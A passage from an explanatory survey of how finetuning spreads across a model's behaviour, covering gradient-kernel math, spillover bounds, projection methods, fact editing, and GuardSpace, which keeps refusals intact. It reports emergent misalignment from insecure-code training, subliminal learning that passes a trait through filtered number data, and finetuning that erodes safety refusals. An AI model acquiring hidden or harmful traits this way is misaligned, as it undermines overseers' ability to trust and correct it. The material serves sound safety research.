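We can split it into contributions from separate layers. Let hₗ(x) be the hidden input to layer l, and let bₗ(x) be the gradient of f(x) with respect to that layer's output. (The backward signal δ is bₗ multiplied by the number e, so the two lie along the same line.) The gradient of f(x) for the layer's weight matrix is the outer product bₗ(x)hₗ(x)ᵀ. The inner product of two such matrices factors as it did for rank-one weight changes, so

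K(x, q) = Σₗ (hₗ(x)·hₗ(q)) (bₗ(x)·bₗ(q)).

Each layer contributes its hidden-input overlap multiplied by its backward-signal overlap. For text, each layer's term is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from x and one from q.

A single linear layer with one output has b = 1, so K(x, q) is x·q and we recover the earlier result. If we finetune one matrix in a deep network and freeze the others, the sum has one term, which is zero for any hidden input orthogonal to those from finetuning, whatever the backward signals are. If we train every layer, K(x, q) is zero only when every layer's term is zero or when positive and negative terms cancel.

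The network with two linear layers, b = (1.34, 0.67) and v = 1.50, fails the test at its second layer. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first layer contributes nothing to the kernel because the inputs are orthogonal. The second layer receives 2.01 and 0.67, so it contributes their product, 1.34. The kernel of (1, 1) with itself is 8.50. Raising the response to (1, 1) by 2 should therefore raise the response to (1, −1) by 2 × 1.34/8.50, or 0.32. The actual rise was 0.28.

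The approximation is much worse for a larger change. If the label is −5 instead of 5, the response to (1, 1) has to fall by 8. The linearised model predicts that the response to (1, −1) will fall from 1 to −0.26, but it rises to 1.28.

A layer's term is also zero if only the backward signals are orthogonal. As with orthogonal weight changes, this gives a weaker guarantee, because it covers only the output f whose gradient we took. Other outputs on the same text need separate tests.

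### When finetuning a language model is close to linear

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, finetuned RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They tested whether the linearised model predicted the change in outputs and whether the gradients stayed roughly fixed. On 12 of the tasks, a classifier built from the kernel alone did about as well as finetuning, and 8 of those 12 consistently met both conditions.

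The thresholds were generous. The linearised model passed if it reproduced half of finetuning's improvement, and the gradients counted as fixed if kernel entries changed, on average, by less than twice their original size. The researchers reported that they chose these cut-offs by hand.

The wording of the task made a large difference. RoBERTa learned in pretraining to fill in missing words, so a sentiment task can end with "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible". On some tasks, finetuning beat the kernel by up to 16 points without such prompts but by only about 3 points with them. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about very wide networks. If the pretrained model can nearly solve the task already, its errors are small, so it needs only a small change. A model with a randomly initialised output layer starts with large errors and can't meet that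 condition. The kernel also did badly where the prompt was poor. To classify types of question, they used only a colon as the prompt, and with 64 examples per class the kernel scored 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for finetuning.

Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for the early steps of Adam by approximating Adam with sign descent. This kernel is the dot product of g(q) with the signs of the entries of g(x). It can be nonzero even when the two gradients are orthogonal, so orthogonality doesn't guarantee that Adam preserves the output, just as it doesn't in a single layer. LoRA changes the kernel less. If the rank is large enough, the random matrix in each adapter approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, and therefore the kernel.

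*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) encourages linearity during finetuning by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the parameters back toward their pretrained values θ₀. The paper proves that the penalty limits how far the parameters can move, and uses this to bound the gap between the finetuned model and its linearised version. The bound still grows with training time, whatever the strength of the penalty.

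They tested this with rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa-base, using CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2, which asks whether opinions are positive.

| λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: gap from linear | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: gap from linear | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
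| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty makes finetuning more linear with little loss of accuracy. The SST-2 figures support this only weakly. With λ = 10, the parameters moved 87% less than without a penalty, but the gap shrank by only 17%. With λ = 0.1, the parameters also moved less than without a penalty, but the gap grew. So we can't infer from a small weight change that the linear approximation is good.

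All of this evidence comes from small models, and most of it from classification. In Hidekel and Raviv's image experiments, estimates made at the pretrained weights were almost orthogonal to the real changes, which is a reason to doubt that long finetuning runs stay linear. For a large chat model trained on thousands of long answers, it seems safer to treat the kernel as a description of only the first training steps.

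### A lower bound on spillover

We can use orthogonal gradients to predict when an output will stay the same. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves that under certain conditions, finetuning on a few examples must change the outputs on other inputs.

They measure spillover on an evaluation distribution, meaning whatever population of inputs the finetuning was not supposed to affect. With θ̂ for the finetuned parameters,

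Spill = ½ E‖f_θ̂(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²,

where E is the average over that distribution. Let Jₓ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the model's outputs on x, and define

K_eval = E[JₓᵀJₓ].

For a small parameter change Δ, ΔᵀK_evalΔ is approximately the average squared change in the outputs on the evaluation inputs. The tangent-space overlap γ is a number for which

vᵀK_evalv ≥ γ²‖v‖²

for every v in the tangent space of the finetuning examples. In other words, a unit step along any direction in that space changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ, in root-mean-square terms. If the space contains even one direction that has no effect on the evaluation outputs, γ is zero.

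The proof for a linear model f(x) = θ·x uses a matrix X, whose rows are the finetuning inputs, and a vector r₀, which contains the pretrained model's errors on those inputs.

1. Gradient descent keeps Δ in the span of the inputs, which is the tangent space here.
2. Fitting the labels requires XΔ = −r₀. If σ_max is the largest singular value of X, then ‖XΔ‖ is at most σ_max‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r₀‖/σ_max.
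3. The spillover is exactly ½ΔᵀK_evalΔ. By the definition of overlap, this is at least ½γ²‖Δ‖².

Combining the last two steps gives

Spill ≥ ½(γ‖r₀‖/σ_max)².

When the layer with pretrained weights (2, 1) is finetuned on (1, 1) with the label 5, the initial error has size 2, σ_max is √2, and Δ is (1, 1). If every evaluation input is (1, 0), a unit step along (1, 1) changes the response by 0.71, so γ² and the bound are both ½. The actual response rises from 2 to 3, which is also a spillover of ½. If every evaluation input were (1, −1), both the overlap and the spillover would be zero.

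Gradient descent already makes the smallest weight change that fits the label, so asking for a smaller one would not help. The change (0, 2) would not affect the response to (1, 0), but it is larger.

### Extending the proof to nonlinear models

In a nonlinear model, gradients change as the parameters move, so Δ can leave the original tangent space and the outputs can differ from the linear prediction. Awasthi and colleagues control both effects by assuming that the Jacobians change smoothly, that the gradients of the finetuning outputs are linearly independent, and that the initial errors are small.

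The proof first adapts a standard result to show that gradient descent fits the labels without moving far. It still has to move at least ‖r₀‖/(2σ_max), where σ_max is now the largest singular value of the stacked gradients, since the outputs would not change enough otherwise. Adding up the steps then shows that the part of Δ outside the original tangent space is at most proportional to ‖r₀‖². The error of the linearised model is also proportional to ‖r₀‖². The part of Δ inside the tangent space is proportional to ‖r₀‖, so it dominates when the initial errors are small enough. This gives the same bound as in the linear case, with a smaller constant in place of ½.

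Theorists usually use the fact that parameters stay near their starting point to prove that training will behave well. Here the same fact guarantees spillover, because it leaves the parameters so few directions to move in.

The bound weakens as the finetuning set grows, because more examples enlarge the tangent space and γ depends on the direction in that space that affects the evaluation outputs least. In the example with evaluation input (1, 0), we can add a second finetuning example, (1, −1) with the label 1. The pretrained layer already outputs 1 for this input, so Δ remains (1, 1) and the spillover remains ½. But the tangent space is now the whole plane, which includes (0, 1). A step along (0, 1) doesn't change the output for (1, 0), so γ drops to zero and the theorem no longer gives any guarantee.

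Language models reach this limit quickly. They produce one output per vocabulary entry for each predicted token, so 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000, give 10 billion outputs. A model with 7 billion parameters can't have 10 billion linearly independent gradients, so one of the theorem's assumptions fails. The theorem suits an edit with a few outputs much better than ordinary instruction tuning.

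### Experiments with adjustable overlap

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data in which they could set the overlap. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. They pretrained a linear model and a small network with one attention layer, each on 5,000 examples from two populations, A and B. They then finetuned each model on up to 100 examples from A with altered labels. They averaged every result over 40 trials.

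In one set of experiments, the vectors in each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 finetuning examples, the average squared change on B was as follows.

| Model | No shared directions | All directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

Spillover also rose with γ when γ was computed from the pretrained gradients. This supports the mechanism more than it supports the bound. Each input to the linear model, flattened into one long vector, lies near a 30-dimensional subspace (five vectors with six directions each). The span of 32 such inputs must include directions that are almost entirely noise, so γ is tiny even when A and B share everything. The spillover guaranteed by the bound is then probably far below the amount observed.

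Another set of experiments tested whether finetuning changes the responses to inputs less when they are further from the finetuning examples. A and B had the same average, but B was more spread out, so at the higher settings its inputs lay much further from the finetuning examples. Spillover increased with distance, so distance alone does not protect an input. This result is nearly guaranteed for the linear model, because the response to x changes by Δ·x, and making x ten times as long makes the squared change a hundred times as large.

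They also penalised movement away from the pretrained parameters. In the attention network with 100 finetuning examples, the penalty reduced the movement substantially, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. To check whether B was simply hard to learn, they finetuned the attention network on examples from both populations, and its error was small.

The finetuning runs used 50 steps of Adam, while the theorem covers only gradient descent. The trends evidently don't depend on that difference, at least in models this small.

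### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues finetuned language models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned on unrelated prompts as well, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nief, Fu and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that later work reproduced it across several model families and sizes. Awasthi and colleagues suggest tangent-space overlap as a plausible cause, but say that a more detailed study is needed to confirm this in real language models.

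Gradient overlap explains why finetuning on a narrow dataset can change answers to unrelated questions. A request for code and a request for advice share many tokens, and their hidden inputs probably share a large component at every layer. The answers would stay exactly the same only if every layer's term in the kernel were zero or the terms cancelled.

Spillover doesn't explain why the new answers are harmful, because it is a squared change. A model that became kinder on unrelated prompts would have the same spillover as one that became crueller by the same amount, so we also need the sign of the change. For some question q, let f(q) be the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one. A small step that makes insecure code more likely changes f(q) in proportion to the dot product of the gradients of the code's log-probability and f(q). Emergent misalignment would follow,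 at least for the first steps, if this dot product were positive for most questions. Mathematically, it can be positive, negative or zero, and pretraining determines which. Researchers could measure it before any finetuning, which would test the explanation far more directly than showing again that spillover exists.

### Weird generalization

Betley and colleagues also described a less sinister case. As Awasthi and colleagues summarise it, a model finetuned to use archaic names for birds can adopt a broader 19th-century persona, which changes its answers to questions unrelated to birds. The training data fit two rules equally well: use old names for birds, or write as if it were the 19th century. Why would a model learn the broader one?

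Gradient descent on a linearised model makes the smallest change that fits the data, which can favour a change that many examples share. Suppose that the gradient of each of m examples has a component of 1 along a common direction and a component of 1 along a private direction of its own. Finetuning has to raise the output on each example by 1. Let s be the change along the common direction and p the change along each private one. Then s + p = 1, and the squared length of the total change is s² + mp². This is smallest when

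s = m/(m + 1).

With one example, half of the change goes into the common direction, compared with 91% for ten examples and 99% for 100. The model's output on any new input with the same common component will then change almost as much as its outputs on the training examples did, even if the new input has nothing else in common with them.

This makes weird generalization less surprising, since one shared change to the weights is smaller than a hundred separate ones combined. But the calculation assumes that the gradients share a direction and doesn't explain why they do. If the gradients for archaic bird names mostly shared a direction for writing about birds, the same calculation would give a narrow change. How broadly the model changes depends on which associations it formed in pretraining.

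### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, the training data appear unrelated to the behaviour they change. Nief and colleagues instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They remove every completion that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. They then finetune a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before finetuning.

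Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, proved a theorem about a single small step. We can derive it from the linearised model. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and that one small gradient step on a loss L_T moves the teacher by Δ_T. L_T might be low when the model prefers cats. On any input x, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JₓΔ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce half the squared difference on some set of inputs, it moves by

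Δ_S = η Σₓ JₓᵀJₓΔ_T,

and therefore

Δ_S·Δ_T = η Σₓ ‖JₓΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

To first order, the student's step can't raise L_T, because Δ_T points down the gradient of L_T. The step lowers L_T unless the teacher's step left the teacher's outputs unchanged on every one of the inputs. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats.

For example, let the teacher's weights move from (2, 1) to (3, 2) after training on (1, 1), while the student's stay at (2, 1). On the input (1, 0), the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step to match the teacher on this input moves the student's weights to (2.1, 1). The student's output on (1, 1), which it was not trained on, rises from 3 to 3.1, toward the teacher's 5. If the training input were (1, −1) instead, both models would output 1 and the student's weights would not change.

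Unlike the spillover bound, this theorem gives the direction of the change, but it gives little information about the size. The theorem also doesn't quite describe the experiment. The teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in being instructed to love cats, so there is no Δ_T. The student takes many steps and learns from sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs.

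Nief and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, and it never appeared for dolphins. It disappeared with full finetuning, which is the setting closest to the theorem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because even an effect too small to notice would satisfy it, but something else must account for the large effects.

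LoRA's random matrix would explain only part of these results. It gives orthogonal inputs a random overlap that shrinks as the rank grows, which would fit the decline at high ranks but would not explain why the wolf effect was absent at rank 2, or why the change favoured the teacher's animal. The random seed used to generate the data also mattered much more than the training seed, which normally sets the random matrix.

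Hidden-input overlap does help explain where the effect occurs. Qwen's default system prompt, text placed before the user's message, begins "You are Qwen". When Nief and colleagues finetuned the student with this prompt at rank 32, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Applying the adapter only at the "Qwen" tokens recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and disabling it only there removed most of it. When the system prompt was empty in both training and testing, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that surround every message.

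Each token in such a model receives information only from the tokens before it. The system prompt comes first, so its tokens produce the same hidden inputs whether a number sequence or a question about animals follows. At those positions, the hidden inputs overlap as much as possible, and every training example can change the weights along the same vectors.

Large overlap is still not enough for the student to pick up the preference. When the researchers used a few sentences of gibberish as the prompt in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in at most 10.8% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before finetuning. When they replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in the default prompt, the figure reached 75.8%. The gibberish also produced identical hidden inputs in training and testing, so the difference must come from something else, such as the backward signals. Nief and colleagues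 acknowledge that it is still unknown exactly why errors in predicting digits write a preference for an animal into these weights.

### Training that stays narrow

Developers of aligned models often have the opposite problem, a change that fails to spread. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reports that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

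The calculation for bird names can produce this result too. Let each gradient have a component a along a general direction, such as honesty, and a component b along a direction specific to the training context, such as a particular style of prompt. With many examples from one context, the private directions hardly matter, and finetuning divides the change between the other two. An input from outside the context, with only the general component, then receives a share

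a²/(a² + b²)

of the intended change. If b is three times a, the share is 10%, and more examples from the same context will not increase it. Examples from n contexts, each with a separate direction of its own, raise the share to na²/(na² + b²). That is 50% with nine contexts and 90% with 81.

So the same geometry allows insecure code to change a model broadly and character training to change it narrowly. To predict whether a dataset will have broad or narrow effects, we would have to measure a and b in the pretrained model, and these may differ even between two datasets that look equally narrow.

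## Projecting updates to protect earlier behaviour

Ordinary finetuning preserves a layer's response in directions orthogonal to all the finetuning inputs. Projection methods choose which directions to preserve in advance. They collect inputs whose responses should stay the same, usually from an earlier task, and remove the part of each update that would change those responses. Let the rows of X now be these old inputs, and let N be the projection onto the null space of X. Since Nx = 0 for every old input x, any update of the form ΔW = DN gives ΔWx = 0. The layer's outputs for these inputs therefore stay the same, whatever the new task's data, labels or loss.

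In a single linear layer, projecting an update onto the null space of the old inputs provably leaves the layer's outputs on those inputs unchanged. In a real network, developers have to use a sample of the old inputs and an approximate null space. The sample may miss directions that the old behaviour depends on, and updates limited to the remaining directions may be too weak to learn the new task. Experiments with projection methods therefore show how much of the single-layer result holds in practice.

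### The algorithm

Most projection methods follow the same steps:

1. Run a sample of old examples through the network and record the hidden inputs that enter each weight matrix.
2. For each matrix, compute XᵀX and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the old inputs along its eigenvector.
3. Choose a threshold and treat the directions below it as free. If the columns of U are the free eigenvectors, then N = UUᵀ.
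4. Train on the new task, but replace each proposed update D with DN.
5. Before the next task, record the new task's hidden inputs too and recompute N.

In the earlier two-task example, a layer had weights (3, 2) after learning to output 5 for (1, 1). Learning to output 4 for (1, 0) moved the weights to (4, 2), which raised the old output to 6. With projection, the weights can move only along (1, −1). They end at (4, 1), which gives the correct output for both inputs.

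In a deep network, the method has to project the updates to every trained matrix. If the projections are exact, the first layer's outputs on the old examples don't change, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and its own projection protects them. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, even with nonlinear functions between them, so the whole network keeps its old outputs on those examples. This guarantee is much stronger than the one ordinary finetuning gives for an unseen direction in one layer. If the null spaces are approximate, each layer passes a small error to the next, and the errors can grow.

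### Gradient Projection Memory and Adam-NSCL

In Gradient Projection Memory, Saha and colleagues protect the smallest set of directions that accounts for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared size, such as 95% or 99%. After each task, they subtract the part of the inputs that the stored directions already cover, so they add only new directions. They trained small image classifiers with plain gradient steps and no biases, and in most experiments gave each task its own output layer. These choices closely match the conditions of the single-layer result.

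On ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the final network averaged 72.5% accuracy with no measurable forgetting, compared with 79.6% for a network trained on all the tasks together. These 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the measurement of interference at a layer is still useful. Saha and colleagues computed this interference as ΔWx for inputs x from old tasks. As they raised the threshold, the values clustered more tightly around zero and the network forgot less, which the account predicts.

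In the same study, the method had constrained 78% of the available directions after five unrelated image datasets. Once it constrains all of them, the network can't learn anything new.

Adam-NSCL, which another group published in the same year, uses a different threshold. As *LibContinual* (2025) describes it, a direction is free if its singular value is at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. Under this rule, some directions always count as free, even if the old inputs use every direction heavily. Suppose the singular values are 100, 50, 20 and 5, and the multiple is 10. The last three directions count as free, although they account for 43% of the total. A rule that protects 97% of the total would leave only the last one free.

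The two methods also project at different points. Saha and colleagues could project the gradient because plain gradient descent uses it unchanged. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, which can undo the projection. Suppose the old input is (2, 1). The projected gradient is then a multiple of (1, −2), but Adam's first step from it is a multiple of (1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, that step changes the response to the old input by 0.1. Adam-NSCL instead projects the step after Adam has computed it. If Adam's step is (0.1, 0.1), the projection changes it to (−0.02, 0.04), which is orthogonal to (2, 1).

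Applying the projection last guarantees that the update protects earlier behaviour, but not that it reduces the new task's loss. For the gradient (−3, −1), Adam would also propose the step (0.1, 0.1). Projecting that step gives (−0.02, 0.04), which slightly raises the new task's loss.

A follow-up paper, *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022), reports scores for both Adam-NSCL and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Adam-NSCL averaged 75.0% accuracy and lost 3.0 points on earlier tasks, while EWC averaged 70.8% and lost 2.8. On 25 tasks from another image set, Adam-NSCL averaged 59.1% and lost 7.2 points, while EWC averaged 52.3% and lost 6.7. Adam-NSCL therefore learned the tasks better than EWC did, with about the same amount of forgetting.

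### Editing facts with AlphaEdit

Developers sometimes want to correct a single fact in a language model without retraining it. Many editing methods treat the second MLP matrix in a transformer block as a memory. At the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", the matrix's input is a key k and its output is a value v that encodes the fact. An edit changes the matrix so that k produces a new value.

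Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, add a projection to this procedure. They estimate the keys of existing knowledge from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and let N project onto the directions whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01. The columns of K₁ are the keys to edit, those of V₁ are their new values, and those of K_p are the keys of earlier edits. AlphaEdit finds the matrix D that minimises

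‖(W + DN)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖DNK_p‖² + λ‖DN‖²

and adds DN to W. The first term stores the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the weight change small. The original method uses λ = 1. The problem has an exact solution, so AlphaEdit needs no gradient steps to find D.

With one edit and no earlier ones, the solution is

ΔW = r(Nk)ᵀ/(λ + ‖Nk‖²),

where r is the difference between the new value and the old one. The edit therefore achieves a share ‖Nk‖²/(λ + ‖Nk‖²) of the intended change. Suppose the key is (2, 1) and λ is 1. Without projection, the share is 5/6. If the method protects the direction (1, 0), Nk is (0, 1) and the share falls to 1/2. Editing works well only if the key has a large component outside the protected directions.

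The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original, and generalisation is the same share for rephrased prompts. Specificity measures whether the model retains facts about related subjects. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT, an earlier editing method.

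| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on all three measures, but specificity still fell by more than 20 points. The guarantee covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample, up to the threshold, so an edit can still affect a related subject whose key overlaps with the edited one in the free directions.

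Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly matched the original results for efficacy, generalisation and specificity, but could not reproduce those for fluency and consistency. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusals of unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families, which they attribute to assumptions about model architecture in this kind of editing.

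### Does AlphaEdit's projection do the work?

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what causes AlphaEdit's good results. They found that only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B exceeded the default threshold, so N was almost the identity matrix and left most updates nearly unchanged.

This finding is less decisive than it sounds. The matrix takes inputs with 14,336 entries, so removing 40 directions would leave the average diagonal entry of N at 0.997, even though those 40 could be the ones that old inputs use most. Yang and colleagues ran a better test by switching the projection off. The curves for efficacy, generalisation and specificity almost overlapped with the originals across most of the range of λ.

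Changing λ had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, the weight updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At 0.001 and above, the updates stayed bounded. The researchers conclude that the penalty that λ controls, not the projection, accounts for most of AlphaEdit's robustness. But between 0.001 and 1, changing λ moved the average score by at most 1.6 points on any of three models, so the penalty seems to matter mainly because it prevents a collapse.

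Lowering the threshold so that the projection removed more directions improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation. The formula for a single edit predicts this, since removing more directions makes Nk shorter. New facts depend on the same directions as old ones.

These experiments refute the explanation that AlphaEdit works because its edits avoid the directions of existing knowledge, since at the default threshold the edits avoid very few of those directions. They do not refute the geometric argument for projection, because the default projection changes almost nothing and so hardly tests it, and the stronger projection did protect other facts. But they do undermine the hope that a model has plenty of unused directions in which to store new facts.

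The paper's tables also suggest that the default projection has some effect. With λ at 0.001, AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama was 75.0, compared with 72.2 for a plain penalty of the same strength without the projection. Efficacy and generalisation were almost the same. If the runs differ only in the projection, those few dozen directions account for nearly three points of specificity, compared with a variation of about 0.3 points between random seeds.

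FisherEdit replaces the projection with a separate penalty for each weight, proportional to the average squared gradient of that weight on 1,000 exam questions. For a single token, the gradient of Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, so the penalty is high where the input xⱼ and the backward signal δᵢ are both usually large. The method therefore still uses the geometry of the inputs, but only along the coordinate axes, and it discourages changes to varying degrees instead of blocking them. On the same benchmark, FisherEdit beat AlphaEdit's average by 1.1 to 2.4 points on three models.

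### Protecting reasoning with a fixed null space

Projection has worked much better in a setting with more to protect and more examples to learn from. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, started with Qwen2.5 models that had learned mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning, and finetuned them on other tasks. Their adapter has the form

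ΔW = BCNₛᵀ,

where the columns of Nₛ are the free directions. B and C train, but Nₛ stays fixed, so every possible weight change lies in the approximate null space. The optimizer therefore doesn't matter, and no step needs projecting. (LoRA-Null usually enforces this only at the start of training.)

They ran 512 mathematics problems through the model, protected the directions that held 99% of the hidden inputs' squared size, and treated the rest as free. They then finetuned the 3-billion-parameter model separately on nine tasks, eight testing common sense and one testing the use of software tools. The table shows average accuracy on the new tasks and on the original mathematics benchmark.

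| Method | New tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | – | 63.8 |
| LoRA | 84.7 | 13.9 |
| MiLoRA | 82.6 | 15.8 |
| LoRA-Null | 83.6 | 55.0 |
| LoRA with some old examples mixed in | 84.5 | 60.9 |
| Adam-NSCL | 83.9 | 63.3 |
| Null-Basis LoRA | 84.6 | 63.2 |

Both methods that enforce the null space throughout training kept almost all of the model's mathematical performance. Adam-NSCL took 6.3 times as long and needed about twice as much memory. The protection also extended to data outside the sample. On five reasoning benchmarks, four of which were not used to choose the directions, the model averaged 67.7% before one finetuning run and 67.1% after it.

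Much of the loss under ordinary LoRA is probably a lost habit of writing out steps, not lost mathematical knowledge. The common-sense data trains the model to answer immediately, and in the paper's examples the LoRA model skipped the reasoning on mathematics problems too and got them wrong. After training on tool use, which has a different answer format, the LoRA model still scored 58.2% on mathematics. The experiment shows that projection can protect the habit of writing out steps, but it is weaker evidence that projection protects knowledge.

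Protecting 80% of the squared size worked nearly as well as protecting 99%, but when the threshold was 75%, the average mathematics score after training on each of the eight common-sense tasks fell to 48.1%. The score varied widely by task, from 63.1% after training on a set of science questions to 10.9% after training on questions about social situations. Leaving a direction unprotected causes damage only if the new task changes the weights along it.

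The researchers also tested how quickly the free space fills up. They trained one model on all eight common-sense tasks together, recomputed the null space to protect those tasks as well, and then trained on tool use. Scores stayed at about 64% on mathematics and about 85% on common sense, while the tool-use score rose from 35% to 74%. At the end, 25% of the input dimensions were still free in the attention matrices, 23% in the first MLP matrices and 33% in the second.

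This is encouraging, but it covers only two stages of training. The free dimensions are also weak evidence of capacity by themselves, since old inputs have only 1% of their squared size there. A new task with similar inputs would have little signal to learn from in those dimensions.

The contrast with AlphaEdit makes sense because Null-Basis LoRA protects most of the dimensions, while AlphaEdit protects a few dozen by default. An edit also has to change the response to one particular key, whereas finetuning on a common-sense task can use any free direction that the task's many tokens share.

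### A separate null space for each unit

Every method described so far protects the same directions for all units in a layer. Zhang and colleagues use their three-term formula for ReLU units to argue that this wastes space on inputs for which a unit is inactive.

Suppose the old inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a ReLU unit has weights (2, −3). It outputs 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. A shared projection that protects both inputs prevents any change to the unit's weights. But changing them to (2, −1) would leave both outputs the same. The unit needs protection only for the first input, because it is not active for the second.

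Their method therefore gives each unit its own projection, using the old tokens for which that unit is most active, up to a chosen limit. After each optimizer step, it removes the part of the unit's total weight change that would affect those tokens. The protection is incomplete even in a single layer, because the unit can still become active for other tokens.

They tested this on OPT-1.3b by finetuning the first MLP matrices on Wikipedia text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like the model's original training data. They compared their separate projections with Adam-NSCL at six sizes, with an average of 9 to 60 protected directions per unit. The separate projections caused less forgetting in 24 of 27 paired runs. Adam-NSCL caused 1.1 times as much forgetting at the smallest size and 4.3 times as much at the largest.

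Another of their experiments changes which directions the method protects but not how many, which tests the mechanism more directly. With about 24 directions per unit, the loss rose by 0.025 when the method protected tokens for which each unit was open. It rose by 0.032 more with random tokens and by 0.066 more with the tokens for which the unit was most firmly closed. Choosing at random among the open tokens worked as well as choosing the most active ones. If the method only limited the amount of change, its results would not depend on the choice of tokens in this way.

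The advantage was smaller in other tests. On OPT-6.7b, the two methods led to equally little forgetting, though separate projections allowed slightly more learning. On five ordinary benchmarks, unconstrained finetuning lowered OPT-1.3b's score by 2.9 points, and both types of projection reduced this drop by about the same amount. The method also relies on units that output exactly zero, which most recent language models don't have.

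Penalties again compared well with projections. At its best setting, EWC did about as well as the separate projections. A uniform penalty on distance from the pretrained weights could prevent as much forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new text.

### Keeping refusals

Finetuning can make a chat model answer harmful requests that it previously refused. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which uses projection to prevent this. GuardSpace runs 520 harmful prompts through the model, finds the null space of the resulting hidden inputs, and confines the LoRA update to that space. It also initialises the adapter from the parts of the weights that matter least for the model's responses to harmful prompts.

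Llama-2-7B-Chat was finetuned on school mathematics problems, with unsafe examples making up a tenth of the data. The harmful score is the percentage of new malicious prompts for which a classifier flagged the model's answer as unsafe.

| Method | Harmful score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Special initialisation only | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Projection only | 5.2 | 26.2 |
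| GuardSpace (both) | 3.6 | 28.0 |

Unlike in AlphaEdit, switching off the projection made a very large difference. The harmful score also stayed below 4% as the share of unsafe examples varied from zero to 20%, while LoRA's reached 60%. This is probably because the unsafe examples themselves contain harmful prompts. If their hidden inputs lie mostly in protected directions, the adapter can learn little from them.

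The result depends on new harmful prompts producing hidden inputs similar to those in the sample, and doesn't require safety to have a subspace of its own. The sample also has to be large enough. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and fell to between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

Some models also performed worse after finetuning with GuardSpace. Gemma-2-9B-IT's score on the mathematics problems fell from 77.2% to 70.2%, though ordinary LoRA also lowered it, to 69.8%. The paper defines the free directions as those with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, but 520 prompts of eight tokens each would be enough to span Llama's 4,096 dimensions, leaving no free directions. The results therefore probably depend on a practical cut-off, as in the other methods.

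### Penalising changes in outputs

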